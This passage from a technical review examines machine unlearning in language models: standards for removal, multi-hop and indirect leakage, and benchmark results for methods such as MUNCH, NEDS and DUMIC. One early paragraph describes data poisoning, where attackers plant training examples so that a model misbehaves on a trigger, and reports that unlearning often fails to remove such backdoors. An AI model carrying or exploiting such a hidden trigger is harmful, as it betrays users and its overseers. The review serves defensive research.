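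Yoon, Jun and No give the example of a developer that used mathematics solutions without permission. The model could pass a direct test by refusing to repeat the solutions, but the developer would still benefit from having used them. They therefore recommend testing the model on new mathematics problems that do not reuse the forget-set questions, with a reference model's score as the target. A lower score would not be enough by itself, because damage to the model's reasoning would also lower it.

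Experiments on data poisoning provide some evidence that such effects can persist. Attackers poison a model by adding training examples designed to change its behaviour, for example to make it misbehave when it encounters a trigger. The position paper cites experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which unlearning methods often failed to remove these behaviours, even though the forget set contained all the poisoned examples.

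A developer might reasonably object that nobody wants a model to get worse at mathematics. For many purposes, it is enough that the model no longer reproduces the data. Removing someone's address, for example, involves no wider skill. The case for removing a skill as well is stronger when the skill was the benefit of the data, as with the stolen solutions. Even then, someone has to show how much of the skill came from that data, which is difficult without retraining.

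### Unlearning trained reasoning

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning*, tried to unlearn a reasoning skill. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The forget set was 150 problems from three areas of MATH, a harder benchmark. They compared gradient ascent on all the weights with their own method, MAST, which updates 96 of the model's 112 attention matrices, chosen largely by how reinforcement learning had changed them.

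| Model | Target problems solved (of 150) | Other MATH problems (of 200) | GSM8K (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either kind of training | 34 | 58 | 124 |
| After worked solutions | 43 | 79 | 191 |
| After reinforcement learning | 45 | 77 | 188 |
| Gradient ascent | 22 | 56 | 172 |
| MAST | 37 | 76 | 190 |

MAST caused much less general damage than gradient ascent, but it is hard to say that it removed what reinforcement learning had added. The model from just before reinforcement learning, a natural reference, solved only two fewer target problems than the model after it, while MAST reduced the number solved by eight. The experiment shows that a developer can weaken performance on some kinds of problem while mostly preserving others, which is different from undoing the influence of particular training.

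Zhou and colleagues' probability measurements are more useful for understanding indirect use. They measured how unlearning changed the average log-probability of each token in the worked solution and in the short final answer. After gradient ascent, the average fell by 0.143 for the solution and rose by 0.975 for the answer. Solution tokens therefore became about 13% less likely, and answer tokens about 2.7 times as likely (e^0.975 ≈ 2.65). With MAST, the solution average fell by 0.012 and the answer average rose by 0.078.

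The model solved fewer problems but assigned higher probability to the correct answers. In all eight problems that it got right before MAST and wrong afterward, the probability of the solution fell but the probability of the answer did not. A developer who looked only at the answer's probability would conclude that unlearning had failed or backfired. One possible explanation for the higher probability is that an answer is easy to predict at the end of a correct solution, even for a model that can no longer produce that solution. If the researchers scored the answers in that position, the rise is weak evidence of what the model could work out for itself.

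### WMDP as a proxy for applied ability

Indirect use would matter most if a model failed questions about a dangerous subject but still helped somebody with a task that depends on it. WMDP is the usual test for unlearning such knowledge, and researchers count lower accuracy on its biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions as more successful unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No classify the test as a measure of suppressed capability rather than of unlearning as they define it, because there is no defined set of training documents to remove.

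Even as a measure of capability, WMDP is indirect. To solve a practical problem, a model has to recognise which knowledge is relevant, apply it in the right order and notice when something has gone wrong. A multiple-choice question already points to the relevant knowledge and leaves most of the other steps untested. The forced-choice format also creates scoring problems.

A multiple-choice score can understate or overstate what a model can do in practice. In a harmless field such as programming, a model might fail to pick the name of a sorting algorithm from four options but still write a program that sorts correctly, or it might pick the right name but be unable to write the program. A WMDP score near 25% is therefore good evidence that a model can no longer answer that kind of question, but weaker evidence about what it could help someone do.

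Multi-hop questions would come closer to testing whether a model can use the knowledge, but Shah and colleagues' method of building them works poorly for such specialised subjects. WMDP itself needed experts to write its questions and reportedly cost more than $200,000 to create.

### Never learning it in the first place

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about potentially dangerous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models had little of the targeted knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times the resistance of existing methods applied after training.

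The filtered models never had the removed knowledge, so their resistance to retraining suggests that methods applied after training often leave something behind that makes relearning easier. It does not show that the leftover knowledge helped models unlearned after training with practical tasks before retraining.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. They lacked particular knowledge but kept the general ability to read and apply it. An unlearned model that fails a practical task may likewise lack only the knowledge, which a search tool could supply. *Deep Ignorance* relied mainly on questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so it doesn't show how much filtering reduces a model's help with real tasks.

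### A paired test of applied use

None of the unlearning experiments described here gives a model a practical task that depends on a removed fact and compares its success with a reference model's. A researcher could run such a test safely with an invented software library. One model would learn the library's full documentation, and a reference model would learn the same documentation minus a chosen set of facts. The researcher would then make the first model unlearn those facts and keep for the test only the ones it could no longer state in any of several wordings.

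The tasks would require the removed facts without being direct questions about them. For example, if one removed fact is that a certain function numbers items from 1 instead of 0, the task could be to repair a program that skips the first item in a list. Automatic tests would check whether the repair works. Each model would attempt every task twice, once without the missing fact in the prompt and once with it. The second attempt would show whether the model can still do the task when given the fact.

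Suppose the results were as follows.

| Model | Without the fact in the prompt | With the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 80% |
| Unlearned | 45% | 70% |

The reference model succeeds on 30% of the tasks without the fact, perhaps by trial and error. The unlearned model does better without the fact and worse with it, so it seems to have kept some of the removed knowledge while losing some general ability. Let s be the share of tasks for which it can still use the removed fact. If it succeeds on 70% of those and does as well as the reference model on the others, then

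0.70 × s + 0.30 × (1 − s) = 0.45

and s is 0.375. The model would still be using more than a third of the facts that it could no longer state.

The second attempt would also expose methods that make a model fail whenever a subject comes up. If the unlearned model scored only 35% when given the fact, a low score without it would be weak evidence that the knowledge was gone.

Tests with an invented library would not show what happens with knowledge that a model has absorbed from thousands of documents. To study that, researchers could use pairs of models like those in *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They could apply unlearning to the unfiltered model, then compare it with the filtered one on harmless biology tasks that draw on the material that was filtered out.

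## How far should removal reach, and can methods reach that far?

How far removal should reach depends on its purpose. If the aim is to undo the influence of particular documents, the model can keep whatever its other training data support, even the fact itself. If the aim is to keep the fact from users, the developer may also have to remove or block other facts that lead to it. Existing methods can block many indirect answers, but they usually damage related knowledge. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from benchmarks built by their designers.

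### Two standards

Yoon and colleagues defend the retraining standard, even though it requires an unlearned model to keep any removed fact that also appears elsewhere in the training data. A model that refused to state such a fact would have lost something it learned from data the developer was allowed to use.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues built the *DUSK* benchmark around this requirement. Some of the knowledge in its documents appears in both the forget and retain sets, and some appears in only one. A good method removes the knowledge found only in the forget set and keeps the shared knowledge, so one that erased everything in the forget documents would do badly.

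Shah and colleagues argue for a different standard on behalf of users and regulators, under which the content should be fully inaccessible however somebody asks for it. They call for "outcome-level guarantees, not phrasing-specific ones" and point out that indirect questions are a normal way to use a model. Someone might ask who wrote the book about Katniss Everdeen without mentioning *The Hunger Games*, so a removal that works only when the user gives the title would fail in ordinary use.

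Their paper's formal definition of unlearning also uses the retraining standard, which can conflict with the outcome standard. For example, a model that learned who wrote *The Shining* from pages outside the forget set could meet the definition but fail the outcome standard.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* extends the outcome standard to deduction, arguing that unlearning must dismantle the knowledge that supports a target fact. Yoon and colleagues object that somebody must decide which connections count and how far to follow them, and that the training data does not determine either choice. They are right, but developers make similar choices whenever they write a policy on what a model may disclose. Yoon and colleagues also accept that non-disclosure is often enough when the goal is only to control outputs.

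### A private address, a novel and a weapon

Suppose a leaked document contains a woman's home address, which appears nowhere else in the training data. Under either standard, the unlearned model should not be able to give the address. But suppose the retain set also includes a news article that says she lives above a certain bakery and a directory that lists the bakery's address. A retrained model could combine the two, so the retraining standard would let the unlearned model do the same. The outcome standard would require the developer to break the connection, most sensibly by removing the fact that she lives above the bakery, since few other people need it.

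The outcome standard is probably closer to what she wants, because it matters little to her which document a stranger's answer came from. Another weakness of the retraining standard is that a model may invent answers after losing the relevant evidence, as a retrained model would. Yoon and colleagues accept this, but for a home address, a refusal is much better than an invented address where somebody else may live.

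The outcome standard is harder to apply to a public figure. So many facts point to Musk as Tesla's chief executive that blocking every deduction would remove much ordinary knowledge about cars, rockets and business. A developer might reasonably agree to remove his private details but not his role at Tesla.

For a copyrighted novel, how far removal should reach depends largely on what the publisher wants to protect. Copyright generally covers a book's wording more than facts about it. A model retrained without the Harry Potter books could still learn from reviews and fan pages that Harry is a Seeker. If it answered a question about Quidditch correctly, that would not show that it could reproduce a page of the novel. The retraining standard, together with a test for copied passages, suits this case fairly well. The Katniss Everdeen example shows how people ask indirect questions, but a publisher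 would have little reason to hide an author's name, which is on the book's cover.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate the books from the fan pages without outside information or manual work. The outcome standard has the same difficulty, because someone must first decide which of the model's knowledge about Harry Potter is protected.

The retraining standard is least suited to hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants a model not to help build a weapon does not care which document taught it how. Deleting a chosen set of papers and retraining would meet the standard even if the model could still learn the same procedure from textbooks. The outcome standard fits the developer's purpose better, but it needs a limit, because preventing every possible deduction would mean removing much of basic science. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model should withhold only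 step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. One possible limit is to remove only specialised knowledge that few legitimate users would miss.

### How many hops?

Choi and colleagues leave open how many hops a removal should cover, but warn that trying to remove all multi-hop knowledge through training could be catastrophic.

This danger is greatest if removal means deleting every fact within a certain distance of the target. Blocking a chain does not require that, because one missing link breaks every chain that passes through it. If a model has truly lost the fact that Musk runs Tesla, it cannot go from Tesla through him to his birthplace, the country it is in, or that country's currency, even if it keeps all the later facts. A limit on the number of hops then limits how much the developer tests.

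With deduction, however, the developer does have to remove additional facts. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, knowledge editing follows a changed fact forward to its consequences, while deep unlearning traces a target back to the facts that support it. The supporting facts may themselves depend on other facts, so each further step back can add more facts to remove.

Benchmark designers have set different limits on how far removal should reach. The chained questions in *Erasing Without Remembering* combine the removed fact with only one other fact.

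Dahal and colleagues look for leaks up to three hops away and choose retained facts from beyond that distance. The object of a retained fact must be more than three steps from the object of the removed one, and a search must find no path between them. If the removed fact is that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, the retain set may include his place of birth but not the place where he received the award. This makes it clearer what the model should keep, but the retain set cannot be used to check what happened to closely related facts.

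### Damage to nearby facts

Shah and colleagues measured this damage after trying to remove everything about a famous person. If the target is Stephen King, the fact that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* is one fact away, and the fact that Torrance is a writer is two facts away. They also tested whether the model could still use common relations, such as "spouse", for unrelated or distant entities. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is the average for one-, two- and three-hop questions about the target, where lower is better.

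| Method | About the target | One fact away | Two facts away | Relations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.3 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 99.1 |
| Prompt to forget | 20.8 | 34.2 | 52.5 | 93.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 44.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Gradient ascent + retain set | 26.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| NPO | 23.3 | 47.1 | 59.9 | 60.5 |
| NPO + retain set | 24.3 | 65.3 | 71.1 | 81.4 |
| ULD | 19.3 | 74.2 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
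| Task vectors | 42.3 | 77.2 | 81.7 | 87.9 |
| Average of all 12 methods | 27.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 76.5 |

On average, the models lost more than a third of their accuracy on questions one fact away from the person they were supposed to forget, but still answered over a quarter of the questions about that person. The methods therefore removed too much related knowledge and too little of the knowledge they targeted. Accuracy was higher two facts away than one fact away for 10 of the 12 methods. The exceptions were the two versions of gradient ascent that protect retained knowledge.

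Forgetting and retention are in some tension, but the tradeoff varies by method. Task vectors preserved the most nearby knowledge but forgot the least. ULD forgot the most and still ranked second in preserving nearby facts. Adding the retain set to gradient ascent raised accuracy on facts one step away by 29 points and reduced forgetting by only about two points.

Some of the loss may not be damage. The identity of the protagonist of *The Shining* is a fact about King's novel, so a model trained without any text about King might not know it. Only such a reference model could show how much of this knowledge should have survived. The loss on relations elsewhere is harder to justify.

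*Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko et al., 2025) generated tests both close to the removed material and further away. In the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of the test cases, although the original model could answer them. This shows that standard tests can miss very large gaps. It is not an estimate of how much ordinary knowledge was lost, because the framework deliberately explores areas where a model might fail.

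Some effect on nearby facts is probably unavoidable when a developer changes the weights. Dahal and colleagues give a short mathematical argument. Let zᵢ be the model's representation of the question to forget, zⱼ its representation of another question, and Δθ the change in the weights. To a first approximation,

‖Δzⱼ‖ ≥ ‖Δzᵢ‖ − L · ‖zⱼ − zᵢ‖ · ‖Δθ‖,

where L limits how quickly the effect of a weight change can vary between neighbouring representations. If the two questions have almost the same representation, the last term is small, so moving one must also move the other.

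The inequality shows that nearby representations will move, but not that the model will give wrong answers. Dahal and colleagues also found that the retained facts most similar to the removed ones had an average answer probability of 0.75 after unlearning, compared with 0.85 for the least similar. Without the probabilities from before unlearning, we can't tell whether part of that gap already existed.

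### Refusing when one step looks forgotten

As a remedy, Choi and colleagues propose MUNCH, which adds a check around an unlearned model to avoid damaging its weights further.

1. GPT-4o splits the question into parts. A question about the occupation of Sydney's head of government becomes "Who is the head of government of the City of Sydney?" and "What is the occupation of that person?"
2. The original model, from before unlearning, answers each part in turn.
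3. The unlearned model calculates how improbable it finds each of those answers. The score is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, so an answer with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1 and one with a probability of 0.01 scores about 4.6.
4. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses. Otherwise it gives the last answer in the chain.

Choi and colleagues set the threshold by comparing scores for the forget set with scores for a separate part of the retain set. The system also keeps a list of the forgotten facts, and a small retrieval model compares each part of the question with that list. If a part closely matches a listed fact, the system does not need to calculate the probability.

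For Llama with gradient ascent and training on the retain set, MUNCH cut probing accuracy on multi-hop questions about removed facts from 88.3% to 6.8%. Accuracy on retained multi-hop questions fell from 93.0% to 80.5%, because the unlearned model also assigned low probability to some retained facts. Results were better overall with NPO instead of gradient ascent, with accuracy falling from 90.0% to 7.4% for removed facts and from 95.4% to 86.2% for retained ones. Phi showed a similar pattern, but its accuracy on retained questions was lower, falling to between 73% and 82%.

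The scores were low even though Llama's top prediction was still the correct object for about two-thirds of the removed facts. The threshold can detect that an answer has become much less likely, even if it is still the most likely one. The stored list may also explain much of this result. Choi and colleagues adapted MeLLo, an editing method that compares answers with stored facts, and applied it to the original Llama. Without any unlearning, accuracy on removed multi-hop knowledge fell from 98.1% to 17.5%, and retained accuracy was 84.8%. MeLLo had the advantage of using GPT-4o to answer the parts of the question as well as to split it.

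MUNCH needs the original model, which still has the fact, and may need a written list of everything people asked the developer to forget. For a privacy request, this could mean keeping the data the person wanted deleted. Choi and colleagues say that MUNCH does not erase multi-hop knowledge from the weights and that more advanced attacks might extract it.

MUNCH could satisfy the outcome standard only for people who use the model through the developer's system. Even they could still deduce the unlearned fact from supporting facts, because separate questions about retained facts should pass the check. Choi and colleagues tested MUNCH only on their adapted version of MQuAKE, so it is unclear how well the threshold would work on other questions.

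### Changing the weights more precisely

Other methods try to make the unlearning itself reach further. KLUE, which Yang and colleagues proposed with *FaithUn*, changes only the neurons that contribute most to an answer and trains only on selected facts that the model has not yet forgotten.

On multi-hop questions, KLUE helped more on Gemma than on Llama. The neurons that contribute most to a direct answer may not be the only ones that can supply the fact. If the model uses different layers to answer a multi-hop question, KLUE could miss the neurons there for the same reason that ordinary methods may.

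*Erase or Hide?* reports another misleading change to neurons, in which common unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons" that suppress the answer while the knowledge remains. Its method, Ssiuu, adds a penalty to discourage this. When the researchers retrained the models, whether on private data or on ordinary instruction-following examples, Ssiuu did better than competing methods. These tests measure whether knowledge comes back after more training, so they do not show that the models had stopped using it indirectly.

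PERMU, the method from *Erasing Without Remembering*, trains a model to imitate answers to garbled questions, a goal that comes closer to the retraining standard. When the garbling obscures whom a question is about, the answer should resemble that of a model never trained on facts about that person. This takes less compute than training such a reference model, but it is an imperfect substitute because a garbled question also hides facts that the model should keep.

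On PERMU's own benchmark, recall on reversed questions was still well above the reference model's after unlearning. PERMU's training garbles the question about Charles's son, but the reversed question, about William's father, starts from a different name.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (October 2026) introduces KARU, which uses reinforcement learning to weaken associations between pieces of knowledge. The researchers tested it on RWKU, a benchmark they did not build. On Qwen2.5-7B, KARU's overall forgetting score was 31 to 33% lower (lower is better) than that of RULE, an earlier method, with moderate changes in retained knowledge. On Llama-3.2-3B, the improvement was 7% with one training algorithm and 20% with another.

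KARU also left the model's predictions more spread out where the removed knowledge would appear, which is a sign of lower confidence. However, a model that never learned a fact might still make a confident wrong guess. RWKU has no multi-hop questions, so these results do not show whether weakening associations stops a model from chaining them.

### Protecting the neighbours

NEDS, the method that Dahal and colleagues propose, tries to confine unlearning to the target by protecting the ten most similar facts around it in a knowledge graph. Let p be the current probability of the answer to forget, p₀ its original probability, and pₙ the current probability of the correct answer to neighbouring question n. Apart from a constant factor, NEDS minimises

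log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) + λ · Σ wₙ · (−log pₙ).

The first part is NPO. The second grows if the model starts to forget a neighbouring fact. The weights wₙ can give some neighbours more influence, and λ balances forgetting the target against protecting its neighbours.

This objective does not target multi-hop questions or supporting facts. If NEDS removes indirect answers, it does so because the target itself has become harder to use. On the GONE benchmark, NEDS almost eliminated correct written answers to multi-hop questions on both Llama and Mistral, though the Llama results contain inconsistencies. It was less successful with reversed questions. On Mistral, it reduced recall from 63.6% to 43.8%, while plain NPO reduced it to 27.0%. On Llama, recall after NEDS was 27.5%.

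NEDS also had mixed results on retained facts. On Mistral, it had the best recall of the methods tested, but on Llama its recall was 69.8%, slightly below the original model's and far below NPO's 93.8%. GONE's retain set consists of distant facts, so these results do not directly test whether the ten neighbours helped to protect facts close to the target.

Dahal and colleagues tested NEDS on RWKU, which measures knowledge about closely related entities. The overall score for removed knowledge fell from 79.6 to 50.9, the best result among the five methods compared. But the score for neighbouring knowledge, which NEDS was meant to protect, fell from 90.7 to 57.7, while with the other four methods it stayed between 81.9 and 86.7.

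The paper's explanation is that RWKU's neighbours are closely entangled with the targets, but the training data may be a simpler reason. For this experiment, the researchers drew the facts to retain from RWKU's tests of general abilities, including reasoning, factuality and fluency, so the model may have had few true neighbours to train on. This choice also makes NEDS's good scores on general abilities less informative, because its training included material from those tests.

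It is also unclear how much the choice of neighbours matters. When Dahal and colleagues replaced up to 80% of them with random, distant entities, recall on retained facts hardly changed, going from 88.2% to 89.4%. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that training on almost any true facts would have worked as well. The unlearning was also very weak, so there was little damage to protect against.

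### Cutting the supporting paths

The methods above act on the target fact in the hope that indirect answers will disappear with it. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that this overlooks logically related knowledge, and propose removing some of that too. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (September 2026) presents DUMIC, a method with a procedure for choosing which related facts to remove.

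For example, a model that loses the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it retains the fact that Arthur is their father. DUMIC has three stages.

1. **Search.** Starting from Ron, the program asks the model for related facts and collects the people and things it mentions. It also reads likely entities from the model's middle layers, using a technique called the Jacobian lens, in case the model has a connection that it did not write down. It then asks how each entity relates to the previous one and continues until it reaches Ginny or a length limit.
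2. **Select.** Another language model checks whether the facts on each path really support the target. The program also uses multiple-choice questions to check that the original model knows them and to measure its confidence.
3. **Sever.** An algorithm finds a set of facts that breaks every path at the lowest total cost. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. The developer adds these facts to the target and applies an ordinary unlearning method to the whole set.

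Suppose the model's confidence is 0.95 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.90 that he is Ginny's, 0.92 that Molly is Ron's mother, and 0.85 that she is Ginny's. To stop the model from deducing through either parent that Ron and Ginny are siblings, an unlearning method must remove at least one fact about each parent. Removing the two facts about Ginny gives the lowest total confidence removed, 0.90 + 0.85 = 1.75, and lets the model keep the facts about Ron's parents. This choice would still work if the model knew that Arthur and Molly were married, because neither parent would be linked to Ginny.

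A model's confidence in a fact is only a rough measure of how much users lose when that fact is removed. A fact the model is unsure about may matter more to them than one it knows perfectly.

#### What the cut achieves

The researchers built a graph of facts from the Harry Potter books and chose 100 targets for each of two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B-Base. They compared removing only the targets, removing all the supporting facts they found, and removing the selected cut.

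Their main score has the same name as the earlier Unlearning Effectiveness Score (UES) but uses a different calculation. A path scores 1, meaning fully broken, if the model gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, the score is the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the path's weakest fact. In the table, "nearby answers" is the share of neighbouring facts on which the model answered as before, and "reasoning" is its accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard.

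| Model and method | Facts removed | UES | Nearby answers (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | None | 0 | 100 | 90.0 |
| Qwen, NPO | Targets only | 0.794 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| | Targets and all support | 0.965 | 64.7 | 87.8 |
| | Targets and cut | 0.926 | 77.7 | 88.2 |
| Gemma, original | None | 0 | 100 | 81.4 |
| Gemma, NPO + retain set | Targets only | 0.387 | 92.6 | 77.8 |
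| | Targets and all support | 0.999 | 19.6 | 66.2 |
| | Targets and cut | 0.583 | 84.4 | 74.4 |

In these runs, the cut broke more paths than removing the targets alone and did much less damage than removing every supporting fact. With NPO on Qwen, it kept most of the benefit of the larger removal and avoided about half of the additional loss in nearby answers. A high UES can mean that the model is broken. With plain NPO or gradient ascent on Gemma, removing all the support reduced both nearby answers and reasoning to zero, yet gave a perfect UES of 1.

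Even on Qwen, removing only the targets broke most of the supporting paths, although the researchers didn't deliberately include any supporting facts. The targets may have supported one another, since the researchers chose the facts with the most supporting paths from a single fictional world. The unlearning may also have affected similar facts. Either way, removing only the targets would probably give a different result for 100 unrelated removal requests.

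The measure of nearby answers leaves out the target's supporting facts, so it does not count the loss of knowledge that DUMIC removes on purpose. A user who asks who Ginny's father is would notice this loss. It also fails the retraining standard, because a model retrained without the sibling fact would still have learned who her parents are.

#### Missed paths and larger requests

A model can still deduce a fact if one path to it survives, and the cut cannot deliberately break a path that the search has missed. DUMIC's search found at least one valid path for 96% of Qwen's targets and 93% of Gemma's, but it found fewer paths in total than the reference graph contains, with 2,618 compared with 3,197 for Qwen and 1,376 compared with 2,794 for Gemma. Reading the middle layers increased the number of valid paths by 18% for Qwen and 66% for Gemma.

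The method became less effective as the forget set grew. On Qwen, the average UES across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. The researchers suggest that their search covered the additional targets less well because these had fewer supporting paths. The search averages about 80 seconds per target, so 1,000 targets would take roughly 22 hours before unlearning begins.

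Results also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. When they used LoRA on Qwen instead of updating all the weights, gradient ascent with the cut raised UES from 0.109 to 0.789, but reasoning accuracy fell from the original model's 90.0% to 62.2%. NPO with training on the retain set kept reasoning accuracy at 88.2%, but its UES was −0.051 even with the cut. A negative score means the model had, on average, become more confident in the supporting paths.

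All of these tests used the Harry Potter graph, and UES measures only whether the model still has the supporting facts. A direct test of DUMIC's purpose would give the remaining facts to a judge, or ask the unlearned model to reason from them, and check whether either could still work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings. Running the same test on a private person's address would show whether the search works when a model has only a few scattered facts to connect.
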